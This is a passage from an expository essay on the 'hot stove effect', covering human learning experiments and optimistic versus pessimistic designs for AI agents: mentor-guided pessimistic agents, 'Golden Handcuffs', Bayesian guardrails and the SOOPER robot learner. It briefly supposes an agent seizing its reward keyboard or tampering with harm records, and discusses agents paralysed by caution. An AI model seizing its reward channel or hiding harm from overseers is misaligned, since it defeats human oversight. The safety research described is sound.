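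They also found that the bias shrinks when learners adapt slowly or imprecisely, or remember their results less reliably. Suppose a learner starts with an estimate of 0.5 for the gamble and leaves when the estimate falls below 0. A fast learner moves its estimate halfway towards each new payoff, so one loss takes the estimate to −0.25 and the learner leaves. A slow learner moves its estimate only a tenth of the way, so one loss takes it to 0.35, and it falls below 0 only after four losses in a row. The fast learner has a 1 in 2 chance of leaving after the first trial, while the slow learner has a 1 in 16 chance of leaving after the first four, though it may still leave later.

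However, if the option always pays −1, the slow learner loses four times before it leaves, while the fast learner loses only once. Denrell and March stress that whatever protects a learner from rejecting good options too early also makes it persist with bad ones. In the simulations in *Conformist social learning leads to self-organised prevention against adverse bias* (2022), learners likewise became too averse to risk when they gave a lot of weight to recent results, nearly always chose the option that currently looked best, or both.

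### Sampling a disliked option less often

Few people avoid a disliked option completely. A firm that prefers graduates of one university may still hire a few from another when too many of its preferred candidates turn it down. Denrell (2024), in *Adaptive Sampling Policies Imply Biased Beliefs*, proved that the bias persists in such cases.

In one of his examples, payoffs follow a bell curve with a mean of 0 and a standard deviation of 1. A learner takes two samples, then ten more if their average is positive but only one more if it is negative. Its estimate is the average of all the payoffs it has seen. Across many learners, the mean estimate is −0.141, and 58.7 per cent of the estimates are negative.

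To see why, compare a learner whose first two payoffs average +1 with one whose first two average −1. The lucky learner takes ten more samples, which have an expected average of 0, so its expected final estimate is 2/12, or about 0.17. The unlucky learner takes only one more, so its expected final estimate is −2/3, or about −0.67. Both starts are equally likely, but later samples dilute the good start much more than the bad one.

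The size of the bias is proportional to the standard deviation of the payoffs, so a standard deviation of 5 gives a mean estimate of −0.705. Denrell proved that the bias is negative for any distribution of payoffs, as long as a better first impression always leads to a larger second sample. If a worse first impression leads to a larger sample, the bias becomes positive. An inspector who tests more of a supplier's parts after a poor first batch will tend to overrate suppliers. In both cases, the bias disappears as the number of samples grows.

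### How most learners can be too pessimistic when none makes a mistake

These learners take simple averages and ignore how little evidence an unlucky start has given them. Bayesian learners allow for that, and Denrell proved that their beliefs are right on average, meaning that the mean belief across all learners equals the mean of the prior. But if the prior and the payoffs both follow bell curves, most Bayesian learners end up with a belief below that mean. In the example with two samples followed by ten more or one more, 53.4 per cent ended up below it when the payoffs had the same variance as the prior, and 57.7 per cent when the payoffs had five times that variance.

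A smaller example shows how both results can hold. Suppose an option is equally likely to be good or bad. A good one pays +1 with probability 0.8 and −1 otherwise, for a mean of 0.6. A bad one pays +1 with probability 0.2, for a mean of −0.6. The prior mean is therefore 0. A learner who loses on the first trial stops, and one who wins tries twice more. Bayes' rule gives these results:

| What the learner sees | Share of learners | Probability that the option is good | Expected payoff |
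|---|---|---|---|
| A loss, or a win and then two losses | 58% | 0.20 | −0.36 |
| Two wins and one loss, starting with a win | 16% | 0.80 | 0.36 |
| Three wins | 26% | 0.98 | 0.58 |

The mean of the last column, weighted by the share of learners, is 0. Most learners are pessimists, but their beliefs are moderate because most of them have seen only one payoff. The optimists have more evidence, so some of them hold stronger beliefs. Denrell gives the same explanation for his result.

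Each learner's belief in this example fits its own evidence, and 80 per cent of those who think the option is probably bad are right. But false beliefs are more common among learners whose option is good. Of these, 23 per cent end up thinking that it is probably bad, whereas only 7 per cent of learners with a bad option end up thinking that it is probably good. A population of rational learners can therefore reject many good options and keep few bad ones.

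Denrell points out that an observer could easily misread this pattern. A firm may underrate a university's graduates because of prejudice or faulty reasoning, but also because it hired fewer of them after a bad start.

### Good beans and bad beans

In experiments, people learn more accurately about things they should avoid than about things they should approach. Fazio, Eiser and Shook (2004) tested this in *Attitude Formation Through Exploration* with a computer game called BeanFest. In their first experiment, 88 students tried to survive in a world that contained only beans, which differed in shape and number of speckles. Some kinds added 10 units of energy and others took 10 away, and every turn used up one unit. The students saw each of 36 beans three times, chose each time whether to eat it, and learned what it did only if they ate it.

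In a test afterwards, the students correctly classified 77 per cent of the bad beans but only 61 per cent of the good ones. During the game, they had eaten fewer and fewer bad beans but had not eaten more of the good ones. Students discovered their mistake when they ate a bad bean they had thought was good, but they avoided the good beans they thought were bad and so did not correct those beliefs.

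Another possible explanation was that people pay more attention to bad outcomes. To test this, Fazio and colleagues ran a second experiment with 208 students and told half of them what each rejected bean would have done. If attention to bad outcomes were the cause, these students should still have learned more about the bad beans, but they learned equally well about both kinds. Students who saw only the results of their own choices still learned much more about the bad beans. It did not matter whether the instructions described the game as winning points or as avoiding losses.

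Two more experiments changed how willing people were to take a chance. In one, students worked on mazes during breaks in the game. Those who helped an animal reach food accepted 69 per cent of the beans, while those who helped an animal escape a predator accepted 56 per cent. In the other, students either gained 10 points for a good bean and lost 2 for a bad one, or gained 2 and lost 10. They accepted 73 per cent of the beans when the gains were large and 63 per cent when the losses were. In both experiments, the group that tried more beans had a smaller gap between how much it learned about good beans and how much it learned about bad ones.

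The hot stove effect explained only part of these results. Students tended to judge a new bean bad even when it looked as much like known good beans as known bad ones. This tendency was just as strong in students who had learned the value of every bean, so it did not depend on missing information. People seem to give extra weight to a resemblance to something bad, which can make them avoid things they have never tried.

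### Learning traps

The students' main problem was wrong generalizations rather than bad luck, since the beans had fixed values. They had to generalize from a few beans to many others, and they sometimes did so incorrectly. In *The limits of learning*, Rich and Gureckis (2018) call a false belief that survives extensive experience a learning trap, and they study traps that arise when people pay attention to too few features.

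In the task described in *Can losses help attenuate learning traps?* (Li, Gureckis and Hayes, 2021), participants collect honey from cartoon bees that differ in four features, such as the number of legs and the pattern on the body. Collecting from a friendly bee earns 1 point, and collecting from a dangerous one loses 3. A bee is dangerous only if it has a certain combination of two features, for example six legs and spots. Three quarters of the bees are friendly.

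A participant who loses points to a spotted bee with six legs may conclude that all bees with six legs are dangerous. This rule prevents further losses, but it also makes the participant avoid friendly striped bees with six legs, so the participant never finds out that the rule is wrong. Over 16 bees, it earns 8 points, while the full rule, which is to avoid only spotted bees with six legs, earns 12. In Rich and Gureckis's experiment, fewer than 25 per cent of the participants who saw only the results of their own choices learned the full rule. Most participants who were also told about the bees they avoided learned it.

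Li and colleagues repeated the experiment with 215 adults. In the group with the original payoffs and no information about avoided bees, 39 per cent ended up following a one-feature rule. Across the experiment, full information roughly quadrupled the odds of using the full rule instead of a one-feature rule. *The role of attentional processes* reports the same trap in experiments that also tracked where participants looked.

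Li and colleagues also reversed the payoffs, so that people lost 1 point for approaching most bees and gained 3 for approaching the rare combination. Far more people then learned the full rule. The researchers suggest that frequent losses made people pay closer attention. The hot stove effect could also explain this. With the reversed payoffs, a participant who thinks all six-legged bees are friendly will approach them, and half will sting. The simple rule now makes people overrate some bees instead of underrating them, so they discover the error by approaching those bees.

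The participants' caution is hard to defend as the rational stopping of a Bayes-optimal agent. In Li and colleagues' version, each combination of the two relevant features appeared 32 times. When a combination first appeared, approaching it risked 3 points and could reveal a source worth 32. A participant who knew the length of the game should therefore have tried it unless they put the chance that it was friendly below 3/35, or about 9 per cent. Some participants may have been that sure it was unfriendly, but they would have based that on very little evidence.

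### Children explore more and learn more

Liquin and Gopnik (2022) found in *Children are more exploratory and learn more than adults in an approach-avoid task* that young children are less likely than adults to fall into such a trap. Players decided whether to put each of 16 blocks on a machine. If the block was a "zaff", they won a star or a sticker, and if not, they lost two. Each block had black or white spots or stripes, and three of the four combinations were zaffs.

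Of 42 adults in the first study, 10 per cent learned the true rule, and 69 per cent settled on a rule that used only color or only pattern. Of 64 children aged four to seven in the second study, 70 per cent learned the true rule. This comparison favors the children because Liquin and Gopnik excluded another 31 children whose answers did not match what they had seen.

Their third study applied the same criteria to 64 new children and 45 new adults, and the children still did better. The odds of giving the true rule instead of a one-feature rule were about ten times as high for four- and five-year-olds as for adults, and about three times as high for six- and seven-year-olds. Players also guessed what each of the first four blocks would do before they saw the result. Children and adults made similar guesses but acted on them differently:

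| | Ages 4–5 | Ages 6–7 | Adults |
|---|---|---|---|
| Estimated chance of trying a block they expected to cost them | 76% | 29% | 6% |
| Share of all zaffs they tried | 89% | 77% | 70% |
| Average number of stickers or stars at the end | 8.75 | 10.53 | 11.16 |

The younger children learned the most but ended up with the fewest stickers. They kept trying blocks they expected to lose them stickers, and they did not make full use of what they discovered. The adults' caution was also more reasonable here than in the bee game, because each combination appeared only four times. When a combination first appeared, trying it was worthwhile only if it had a better than 1 in 3 chance of being a zaff. By its last appearance, the chance had to be better than 2 in 3.

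In a fourth study, adults given the kind of evidence that children usually gather learned like children, and children given the kind that adults usually gather learned like adults. This suggests that children and adults differ mainly in how willing they are to explore, not in how they reason about what they find. However, Hayes, Young and colleagues (2025) point out in *Overcoming Learning Traps Through Social Learning* that the players also received explicit hints about the rule, so the evidence may not have been the only thing that affected what they learned.

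### Impressions of other people

People can choose whom to spend time with, so the same process can distort what they think of each other. Someone who trusts a stranger and gets cheated discovers the mistake, but someone who refuses to trust an honest stranger doesn't. Denrell cites a paper by Detlef Fetchenhauer and David Dunning that uses this asymmetry to explain why people underestimate how trustworthy others are.

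Denrell has proposed that the hot stove effect may also contribute to bias against other groups. People can't easily avoid their relatives, neighbors and colleagues, so they have many chances to revise a bad first impression, but they can much more easily avoid members of a group they rarely meet. A few bad encounters may then leave a lasting bad impression of the whole group, even in someone who began with no prejudice.

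Experiments suggest that false impressions last longest when choices usually turn out well. *The road not taken* (Vanlooy, Harris and colleagues, 2026) describes a 2020 study in which participants came to believe that one of two identical options was better, then chose between them repeatedly. When both options usually won points, people stuck with their favorite and kept the false belief. When both usually lost points, people switched between them and discovered that the options were the same.

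Vanlooy and colleagues tested whether the hope of gain or the fear of loss was responsible. Participants first saw 12 balls drawn from one bag and 4 from another. Both bags contained the same mix of two colors, but people tended to associate the more common color with the bag they had seen more often. They then made 84 draws of their own. One color won points in one experiment, with 300 people, and lost points in the other, with 301 people. The other color had no effect in either experiment.

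The false belief faded when participants could only win, but it persisted when they could only lose and losses were rare. At the end, these participants still thought the common color was 7 percentage points more likely to come from the familiar bag, down from about 9 points before they began to choose. When losses were frequent, the difference fell to 1 point.

The result fits everyday avoidance, in which people seldom get hurt and credit their own caution for it. But the effect was small. In the experiment with gains, the group that frequently won ended with a difference of 4 points, which was not statistically distinguishable from zero. But 4 is also not far from 7, so the contrast between gains and losses needs further testing.

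### Careers, investments and firms

The hot stove effect is harder to separate from other causes outside the laboratory. *A Description–Experience Framework of the Psychology of Risk* describes "Depression babies", people who lived through an economic crisis such as the Great Depression and took fewer financial risks afterwards. If they stayed out of the stock market, they would not have experienced its recovery themselves. But they could have read about it in a newspaper, so lack of information can't be the whole explanation. Some may also have learned correctly that crashes happen.

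Regret can produce the same behavior even when people have the information they need. In *Once bitten, twice shy*, participants played two rounds of blackjack. Almost half of those made to regret a good decision in the first round switched to a worse one in the second.

*A Carnegie perspective on intermittent risk taking in entrepreneurship* applies the effect to founders. New ventures fail badly more often than salaried jobs do. A founder who suffers a devastating loss may go back to employment and never learn whether a second company would have succeeded. Founders as a group would then appear risk-averse, even if none of them disliked risk itself. Denrell cites work by Amy Dittmar and Ran Duchin, who used field data to show that the effect can explain how much risk executives at established firms take.

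The evidence that firms abandon good technologies in this way comes mainly from theory. In *Exploration and Exploitation in Organizational Learning* (1991), James March modeled how organizations divide effort between exploring new possibilities and using what they already know. He argued that they tend to improve existing practices faster than they explore new ones, which makes them effective in the short run but can destroy them in the long run.

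Denrell and March's later result provides one mechanism for this. Suppose a factory tries a new process that costs 10 per cent more than the old one for the first year, while the staff learn to use it, but would eventually cost 20 per cent less. If managers review the trial after six months, they will drop the process and never see the savings. Meanwhile, the staff get better at the old process, which makes the next new one look even worse beside it.

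### What frees a learner

The most reliable remedy in these experiments is information about the options people did not choose. It removed the gap between good and bad beans, and it helped most people learn the full rule about the bees. But it may not be enough when conditions change. In *Patterns of choice adaptation in dynamic risky environments*, one option gradually became better or worse. People who saw only the results of their own choices made the best choice 44 per cent of the time after the option had improved and 67 per cent of the time after it had declined. For people who also saw the results of the options they did not choose, the figures were 52 and 64 per cent. The extra information closed about half of the gap, but people were still slow to notice that an option they had rejected was now worth choosing.

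Full information is rare in everyday life, but people can watch each other. Hayes and colleagues had 174 adults play the bee game, and 56 of them fell into the trap of using a one-feature rule. The participants then watched another player, who was in fact simulated, choose which bees to approach, but did not see what that player won or lost. Among the trapped participants, nearly 40 per cent of those who saw the player use the full rule then discovered it themselves, while 93 per cent of those who saw the player use the same mistaken rule they had learned kept it.

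The participants who already knew the full rule kept it when they watched someone use a worse one. In a second experiment, trapped participants also benefited from watching a player who used a different mistaken rule. They can't have learned the right rule by copying that player, so the example seems to have prompted them to try bees they had been avoiding. The success rate of nearly 40 per cent in the first experiment is imprecise, though, because it amounts to only about ten people.

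Other people's choices can also mislead. About half the time, participants who had not settled on a clear rule adopted the one they watched others use, whether it was right or wrong. The crowd may also have the same bias as the individual. Denrell cites research on online reviews showing that if shoppers avoid products with poor ratings, those products get few new reviews, so an unfairly low rating caused by the first few buyers' bad luck can persist and mislead new shoppers who consult the reviews.

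Some attempts to free learners from traps have failed. According to Hayes and colleagues, Rich and Gureckis tried giving each bee unique features, adding randomness to the payoffs, and hiding some of the features. These changes either left the trap as common as before or made it harder for people to learn anything.

Forced trials address the cause of the bias. An employer that can't fill its vacancies with its favorite candidates has to hire others, and so learns how well they perform. A firm could do the same deliberately by fixing the length of a trial in advance, so that an early setback can't end it. In Denrell's model, a fixed sample size removes the bias entirely, but the firm then has to pay for the full trial even when terrible early results are accurate.

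Staff turnover may help in a similar way. When employees leave, an organization loses some of its bad memories, and a newcomer who never saw a new process fail may suggest trying it again. Turnover can thus make an organization's memory less reliable, which Denrell and March found encourages risky and new activities. But the newcomer may also repeat an experiment that failed for good reasons.

### When the stove really is hot

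Avoidance is the right response if the option is as bad as it seemed. The learners in the small Bayesian example who gave up were right four times out of five. An extra trial would have left most of them worse off and confirmed what they already believed.

How sure a learner should be before it tries again depends on what it could gain or lose. Suppose the cat finds an unfamiliar lid that is either always cold or always hot. If the lid is cold, the cat can sit on it 50 times, gaining 1 each time. If it is hot, the cat is burned once and loses 200. Trying the lid is worthwhile only if the cat is more than 80 per cent sure that it is cold. Few cats that have already been burned once would be that sure, and a cat that never sits on a lid again misses out on at most 50.

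*Valence Asymmetry in Cognition* (2026) describes an evolutionary version of this argument: it was adaptive for our ancestors to concentrate on bad things because these tended to have stronger effects than good ones. An animal that misses a meal can usually find another, but one that walks up to a predator may be killed. People in the experiments with beans, bees and blocks risked only points, so the results show that people are often too cautious when mistakes do little harm, not that they are too cautious about real dangers.

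People also explore more or less depending on the situation. In *Human exploration strategically balances approaching and avoiding uncertainty* (2026), participants usually chose to learn about the options they were least sure of. When their overall uncertainty was especially high, they returned to options they knew better. Avoiding uncertainty had both drawbacks and benefits for them, and one benefit may have been avoiding the effort of long deliberation.

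A learner can sometimes gain information without a dangerous trial. *A Description–Experience Framework of the Psychology of Risk* notes that the hot stove effect also depends on whether the learner can take precautions, such as turning off the stove. A cook who has been burned can hold a hand above the stove to feel for heat before touching it. The cat had no way to check and mistakenly treated every lid as hot, but it lost little by doing so.

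## Optimism and pessimism as design choices

The designer of an artificial learner can decide how readily it retries an unpromising option. One way is to change which hypothesis the agent acts on, among those its experience has left plausible. An optimistic agent acts as if the best of them were true, and a pessimistic agent acts as if the worst were. Optimism makes an agent test more than a Bayes-optimal agent would, and pessimism makes it test less. A pessimistic design therefore deliberately makes learning even less complete, in the hope of making the agent safer.

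Sunehag and Hutter (2015), in *Rationality, Optimism and Guarantees in General Reinforcement Learning*, compare options whose returns the agent knows only within a range. One option returns between 0.7 and 0.8, and another between 0.2 and 0.85. An optimist chooses by the highest possible return and takes the second option, while a pessimist chooses by the lowest and takes the first. An agent that considers every value in a range equally likely expects 0.75 from the first option and 0.525 from the second, so on a single choice it agrees with the pessimist.

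Over many choices, the optimist learns the second option's true return. If it is 0.85, the optimist has gained something the pessimist will never learn about. If it is 0.2, the optimist can go back to the first option if it is still able to.

### Why optimism corrects itself

*Optimistic Agents are Asymptotically Optimal* (Sunehag and Hutter, 2012) describes an agent that starts with a finite list of hypotheses, each of which predicts exactly what will follow any sequence of actions. The agent picks the hypothesis and policy that together give the highest predicted value, then follows that policy. When an observation contradicts the chosen hypothesis, the agent discards every hypothesis that predicted wrongly and chooses again from the rest.

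In the two-action example, suppose the list contains only "never" and ten possible starting steps, from 0 to 9. At step 0, the most attractive hypothesis is that the unfamiliar action pays immediately, so the agent tries it. If it gets nothing, the most attractive hypothesis left is that payments start at step 1, so it tries again. It either finds the payments as soon as they start or fails ten times, after which only "never" remains and it takes the safe action forever. With a thousand possible starting steps, it might fail a thousand times in a row.

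This agent eventually acts optimally. Each contradiction removes at least one hypothesis, so a finite list allows only finitely many contradictions. After the last one, the agent's current hypothesis may still be wrong about actions the agent never takes, but the agent receives exactly the reward that hypothesis predicts. The true hypothesis is also on the list and predicts no higher reward for any policy, so no other policy could earn more.

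Sunehag and Hutter also limit the number of errors. With a discount factor of 0.9, the agent falls more than 0.01 short of the best attainable value at no more than about 46 steps for each hypothesis on the list. If the hypotheses give only probabilities, the agent drops any hypothesis that gives the whole history less than a set fraction of the highest probability that any hypothesis gives it. Through bad luck, the agent can drop the true hypothesis. With eleven hypotheses and a fraction of 1 per cent, the guarantee holds with a probability of at least 90 per cent.

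Like asymptotic optimality, this guarantee ignores past mistakes, so an agent could satisfy it by destroying itself, as Sunehag and Hutter admit. An optimistic agent overrates untested actions, so it may try a ruinous one and discover the mistake too late. Optimism therefore suits an agent that can undo its mistakes, such as one learning inside a simulation, but is dangerous near traps.

Sunehag and Hutter suggest combining optimism and pessimism. The agent would first rule out every action that leads to disaster under some hypothesis, then choose optimistically among the rest. But in the Heaven or Hell problem, this rules out both doors, and the agent has to reconsider them.

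### A pessimist that respects precedent

Pessimism became standard in offline reinforcement learning, where the agent can't run trials and has to choose a policy using a fixed set of records. Suppose one treatment helped 700 of 1,000 patients and another helped the only patient who received it. An optimist would choose the second treatment, and no new data would arrive to correct it. Pessimistic methods would choose the first because they subtract a larger penalty from more uncertain estimates (*PAC Guarantees for Reinforcement Learning*, 2026). Jin, Yang and Wang proved in *Is Pessimism Provably Efficient for Offline RL?* (2020) that, for one standard class of problems, no method can do much better than a pessimistic one with the same data.

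*Pessimism About Unknown Unknowns Inspires Conservatism* (Cohen and Hutter, 2020) applies pessimism to an agent that does act, in a world with dangers that its designers can't list in advance. Avoiding feared actions makes an agent safe only if it fears the actions that would harm people. Cohen and Hutter's agent avoids causing anything that has never happened before, so it avoids harmful events as long as they are new.

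The agent ranks its hypotheses by posterior probability and takes them from the top until their combined probability exceeds a chosen share, β. For each policy, it works out the lowest value that any of these hypotheses predicts. It then prefers the policy whose lowest value is highest. That figure is the agent's pessimistic value. Here is an example with four hypotheses and two plans:

| Hypothesis | Posterior probability | Value of a familiar plan | Value of a new plan |
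|---|---|---|---|
| A | 60% | 0.5 | 0.9 |
| B | 25% | 0.6 | 0.8 |
| C | 10% | 0.5 | 0 |
| D | 5% | 0.4 | 0.9 |

A Bayes-optimal agent expects 0.785 from the new plan and 0.52 from the familiar one, so it chooses the new plan and accepts a 10 per cent chance of disaster. With β at 0.8, the pessimist considers only A and B. The new plan's worst value is then 0.8, so the pessimist chooses it too. With β at 0.9, the pessimist must also consider C, which lowers the new plan's worst value to 0. It therefore chooses the familiar plan, whose worst value is 0.5.

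A pessimistic agent explores too little to learn much alone, so Cohen and Hutter give it a mentor, a person or trusted policy that can choose actions on its behalf. At each step, the agent samples one hypothesis about the world and one about the mentor's behavior from its posterior. If the mentor would earn more under those hypotheses than the pessimistic value plus a random positive number, the agent calls the mentor to choose the action. For example, if the mentor would earn 0.8, the pessimistic value is 0.5, and the random number is drawn uniformly between 0 and 2, the agent calls the mentor with probability 0.15. It also calls the mentor whenever the pessimistic value is exactly 0, meaning every plan could end in disaster.

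Cohen and Hutter proved that, if the truth is among the agent's hypotheses, its own policy eventually gets at least as much reward as the mentor's, and the probability that it calls the mentor tends to zero. The agent can also surpass the mentor. In one example, the mentor tosses a fair coin to choose between an action with reward 1 and one with reward 1/2. However close β is to 1, the agent eventually chooses the better action more than half the time.

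The main safety result, the Probably Respecting Precedent theorem, covers any event that a program can recognize, within set limits on time and memory, from the record of what has happened and the action just taken. For any such event, designers can set β high enough that the agent will probably never cause it unless the mentor has already done so.

The proof uses a device much like Leike and Hutter's hell. The agent's hypotheses include a twin of the true world that behaves identically until the event happens and then gives a reward of 0 forever. Until then, the two worlds predict the same evidence, so the ratio between their probabilities stays the same. The true world's probability is unlikely ever to fall far below its starting level, so the twin's is too. If β is high enough, the agent keeps the twin under consideration, and any action that would cause the event has a pessimistic value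 of 0, so the agent chooses something else or calls the mentor.

A dogmatic prior makes an agent fear every departure from one arbitrary policy, whereas a pessimistic agent fears whatever has not happened yet. Designers who want to prevent an event need not know how to describe it, as long as they have an upper limit on how hard it is to recognize and choose a suitable β. Michael Cohen (2020), in a forum post also called *Pessimism About Unknown Unknowns Inspires Conservatism*, gives "Everyone is probably about to be dead" as an example of such an event.

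That β may have to be very close to 1. The chance that the agent breaks the precedent is at most (1 − β) divided by the twin's prior probability. If that prior is one in a million, guaranteeing a chance of at most 1 per cent with this bound requires a β of at least 0.99999999.

Pessimism might also reduce the conflict between an agent's reward and what people want. A Bayes-optimal agent that is unsure whether its reward depends on people's satisfaction or on the keys pressed on a certain keyboard might seize the keyboard to find out. A pessimist that considers both hypotheses would assign this action a low value, because it would leave people dissatisfied and so earn little reward under the first hypothesis. Cohen and Hutter make this argument informally, and it works only if the agent finds the satisfaction hypothesis probable enough to include.

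### Golden Handcuffs

Ebtekar and Cohen (2026), in *Golden Handcuffs make safer AI agents*, get a similar effect without searching for the worst hypothesis. Their agent maximizes ordinary expected value, as AIXI does. Its real rewards lie between 0 and 1, but its prior also allows rewards as low as −L, where L is a large number that the designers choose. In effect, the designers give the agent a false belief. Once it is used to good rewards, it believes it has far more to lose than to gain.

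Suppose an agent used to 0.9 at every step could switch to a scheme that pays 1.0 at every step but carries a risk p of −L forever. The scheme is worth

(1 − p) × 1 − p × L = 1 − p(L + 1).

The expected reward from taking the risk exceeds the agent's usual 0.9 only if p is below 0.1/(L + 1). The agent therefore refuses once p exceeds 0.001 if L is 99, but only once p exceeds 0.1 if L is 0. An agent whose usual reward is 0.5 has more to gain, so even with L at 99 it would accept any risk below 0.005.

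When the value of the agent's best plan falls to −1 or below, a mentor chooses the next action. With L at 99, this happens if every plan carries at least a 2 per cent risk of −99 forever. The agent does not ask for help with smaller risks. If its best plan carried a 1.9 per cent risk and would otherwise yield 1, the agent would go ahead.

Mentors also take over at random, so that the agent can learn from them. At step t, a mentor takes over with probability t to the power −1/3, for a period that slowly lengthens as t increases. At the millionth step, the chance is 1 per cent and, with a discount factor of 0.9, the mentor stays in control for about 23 steps. Mentors then choose nearly a fifth of the actions. By the billionth step, their share is about 3 per cent.

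Ebtekar and Cohen proved that the agent's regret, its total shortfall against the best mentor, grows more slowly than the number of steps, T. More precisely, the agent is noticeably worse than the best mentor on at most order T^(2/3+ε) steps, for any ε above zero. T^(2/3) is 1 per cent of T at a million steps and 0.1 per cent at a billion.

This describes only the rate of growth. The full bound limits the sum of the squared shortfalls, and one of its terms is 6(L + 1)² × T^(2/3). When L is 99, that term alone exceeds the largest possible sum until T reaches about 200 trillion. The agent may learn much faster than the bound guarantees.

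The safety result applies to any event that a program can recognize from the agent's history. Let K be the length in bits of the shortest such program. There is a fixed number C such that if L is at least 2^(K+C), the agent's own policy never triggers the event before a mentor has.

The reason is that, for any simple new event, there are possible worlds in which everything changes once it happens. AIXI's prior gives these worlds more weight if the event has a short description. Suppose that, just after an event, the agent has a 1 in 1,000 probability of being in a world where every reward from then on is −L. Its value is then at most 1 − (L + 1)/1,000, which is −1 when L is 1,999. An agent that foresees this avoids the event.

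A single precedent may not be enough to allow the agent to cause the event itself. If L is a thousand times the required minimum, mentors must cause all of the first 36 occurrences.

The 2020 theorem gives only a high probability of safety, and that probability depends on how much prior probability the true world has. The new result has neither limitation, but each additional bit in the event's description doubles the required L. An event with a 100-bit description needs an L of more than 10^30 even if C is 0, and the regret bound grows at least with the square of L. The agent may therefore have to learn far more slowly to be safe from more complicated events.

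### Whether ignorance justifies pessimism

The axioms of rational choice do not settle whether an agent should be optimistic or pessimistic. Sunehag and Hutter show that a strict set of axioms requires an agent to maximize expected value. They then weaken the axioms to allow optimism, much as the economists Itzhak Gilboa and David Schmeidler did in 1989 to allow pessimism. Sunehag and Hutter defend optimism on practical grounds, arguing that an agent that can't plan its whole life at once needs a reason to explore.

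Wyeth and Hutter consider the choice for the missing probability that arises when some of AIXI's hypotheses stop making predictions. They calculate value with the Choquet integral, a generalization of the average that still works when probabilities add up to less than 1. Suppose an agent gives 60 per cent to an observation that leads to a value of 1 and 30 per cent to one that leads to 0.2, and the remaining 10 per cent is missing. The Choquet integral assigns the missing share to the worse result:

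0.6 × 1 + 0.4 × 0.2 = 0.68.

An optimist would assign the unassigned probability to the better result and get an expected value of 0.76. Rescaling the two known probabilities so that they add to 1 gives about 0.73. The pessimistic figure is the lowest expected value among all complete sets of probabilities that fit the agent's incomplete set.

The Choquet value has the mathematical advantage that a program can approach it from below with better and better estimates when the basic utilities are never negative and vary smoothly enough. This isn't always true of the standard value if some rewards are negative and missing probability is interpreted as death. But Wyeth and Hutter do not think ignorance alone justifies pessimism, and suggest looking for a principled way to rescale the probabilities instead.

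Assuming the worst makes an agent cautious only if the worst possible reward is low enough, as the earlier example with rewards of 1 and 2 showed. Ebtekar and Cohen describe a variant of their agent that counts missing predictions as −L, so that it avoids situations it can't predict.

### A cautious check on another agent

A designer could leave the agent unchanged and put the pessimism into a separate program that checks its actions. Bengio, Cohen and colleagues (2024), in *Can a Bayesian Oracle Prevent Harm from an Agent?*, compare such a guardrail to a committee of experts whose theories all fit the evidence. One of them is right, but nobody knows which. The average of their estimates of the probability of harm could be too low, but the highest estimate can't be lower than the correct expert's. The guardrail therefore blocks an action if any sufficiently plausible theory puts its probability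 of harm above a chosen limit.

The guardrail ranks theories by posterior probability to decide which are plausible enough. It keeps a theory if that theory holds at least a share α of the combined probability of itself and all those ranked above it. For the four hypotheses in the table, an α of 0.1 means the guardrail keeps C, which has 10 of the 95 percentage points held by it and the hypotheses above it, but drops D, which has only 5 of 100.

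Bengio and colleagues proved that if α is small enough compared with the true theory's prior probability, the true theory will probably always be among those the guardrail keeps. The highest risk estimate from those theories is then never below the true risk. If the true theory's prior probability is 1 in 1,024, α must be below about 0.00005 for this to hold with 95 per cent probability.

The guardrail was tested on ten slot machines that exploded if a single reward was too high, and an explosion ended the run. The agent knew ten features of each machine but not which features raised the reward. It made up to 25 choices in each of 10,000 runs. With α close to 0, the guardrail blocked almost every action, so there were few explosions and little reward. With α close to 1, it blocked few actions, and explosions were frequent. At intermediate settings, it did about as well as a guardrail that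 averaged the theories' estimates, sometimes better and sometimes worse. So in this test, the agent could do very little at the settings where the theorem gives strong protection.

The limit on risk per action also has to be low. An agent that takes a 10 per cent risk 25 times has about a 93 per cent chance of an explosion.

The guardrail may also prevent an agent from hiding harm. One theory may predict actual harm and another only the harm that people record. As long as the records are accurate, evidence can't distinguish the two theories, so with a small enough α the guardrail probably keeps both. If the theory of actual harm counts tampering with the records as harm, the guardrail can block the first attempt to tamper.

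### Exploring in a model and falling back in the world

SOOPER, a learning program for robots described in *Safe Exploration via Policy Priors* (Wendl, As and colleagues, 2026), is optimistic when planning and pessimistic when acting. It starts with a safe but mediocre policy that the designers already have, perhaps from a simulator or old data. It learns a model of its surroundings and uses it to look for better policies, with a bonus for visiting situations where the model's predictions are uncertain. Before each real-world action, it adds the penalties for unsafe behavior so far to a pessimistic estimate of those that would follow if it took the action and then switched to the safe policy. If the total reaches a set limit, the safe policy takes over.

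Suppose the budget is 10 and the costs so far are 4. SOOPER may take an action if its pessimistic estimate of further costs is 5, but if the estimate is 7, it hands control to the safe policy. When SOOPER practises in its model, a run ends when the safe policy would have taken over, and SOOPER receives a cautious estimate of the reward that policy would have earned. It therefore learns to avoid the switch if it can safely earn more reward by itself. As its model improves, its cost estimates become less exaggerated, so it can try more actions.

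Wendl and colleagues proved that SOOPER probably stays within its budget throughout learning and that its average shortfall against the best safe policy tends to zero. The proof assumes smooth physical behavior, well-calibrated uncertainty and a safe fallback policy.

In experiments on five simulated tasks, SOOPER started with policies trained under slightly wrong physics. It stayed within the safety limits on all five and did at least as well as any of the three rival methods that also did so. It also succeeded with camera images as input, and with a starting policy trained on 2 million recorded steps. Finally, it drove a real remote-controlled car that had to reach a goal behind three tires. After training, it earned about twice the original policy's reward without breaking the safety limit.

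These results show that pessimism need not stop an agent from learning, at least when the agent has a good fallback and gets many attempts. But the budget limits only average cost, so it doesn't rule out a single disaster. SOOPER also starts afresh after each attempt. Wendl and colleagues leave open the case that the theorems about AIXI address, in which an agent has only one life.

### Paralysis

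A pessimistic agent that considers enough hypotheses may see a possible bad outcome for every action. Cohen concedes that it is unclear how useful the 2020 agent would be at a β high enough for designers to trust it. Rohin Shah, commenting on the post, thought such an agent might end up always deferring to its mentor. The theorem rules out deferring at the same rate forever, because calls to the mentor become rare for any β below 1, but it does not bound how long this takes.

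Cohen and Hutter reply that a cautious agent could still outperform people. They suspect that people often overlook patterns that their own observations make 99 per cent certain, and a 99 per cent pessimistic agent could exploit these. This is plausible for better ways of doing familiar things, as in the coin example, but less so for achievements that no mentor can match. Ebtekar and Cohen acknowledge that if a simple program can recognize such an achievement, their agent won't be the first to produce it, however beneficial it is.

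### When the familiar course is the dangerous one

The same rule can prevent a rescue. Suppose a river is about to flood a town, as it has before, and an agent expects a reward of 0 from then on if it does nothing. Opening an untried floodgate would keep its reward at 0.9, but the agent sees a 1 per cent chance that this leads to −99 forever. Opening the gate is worth

0.99 × 0.9 − 0.01 × 99 = −0.099.

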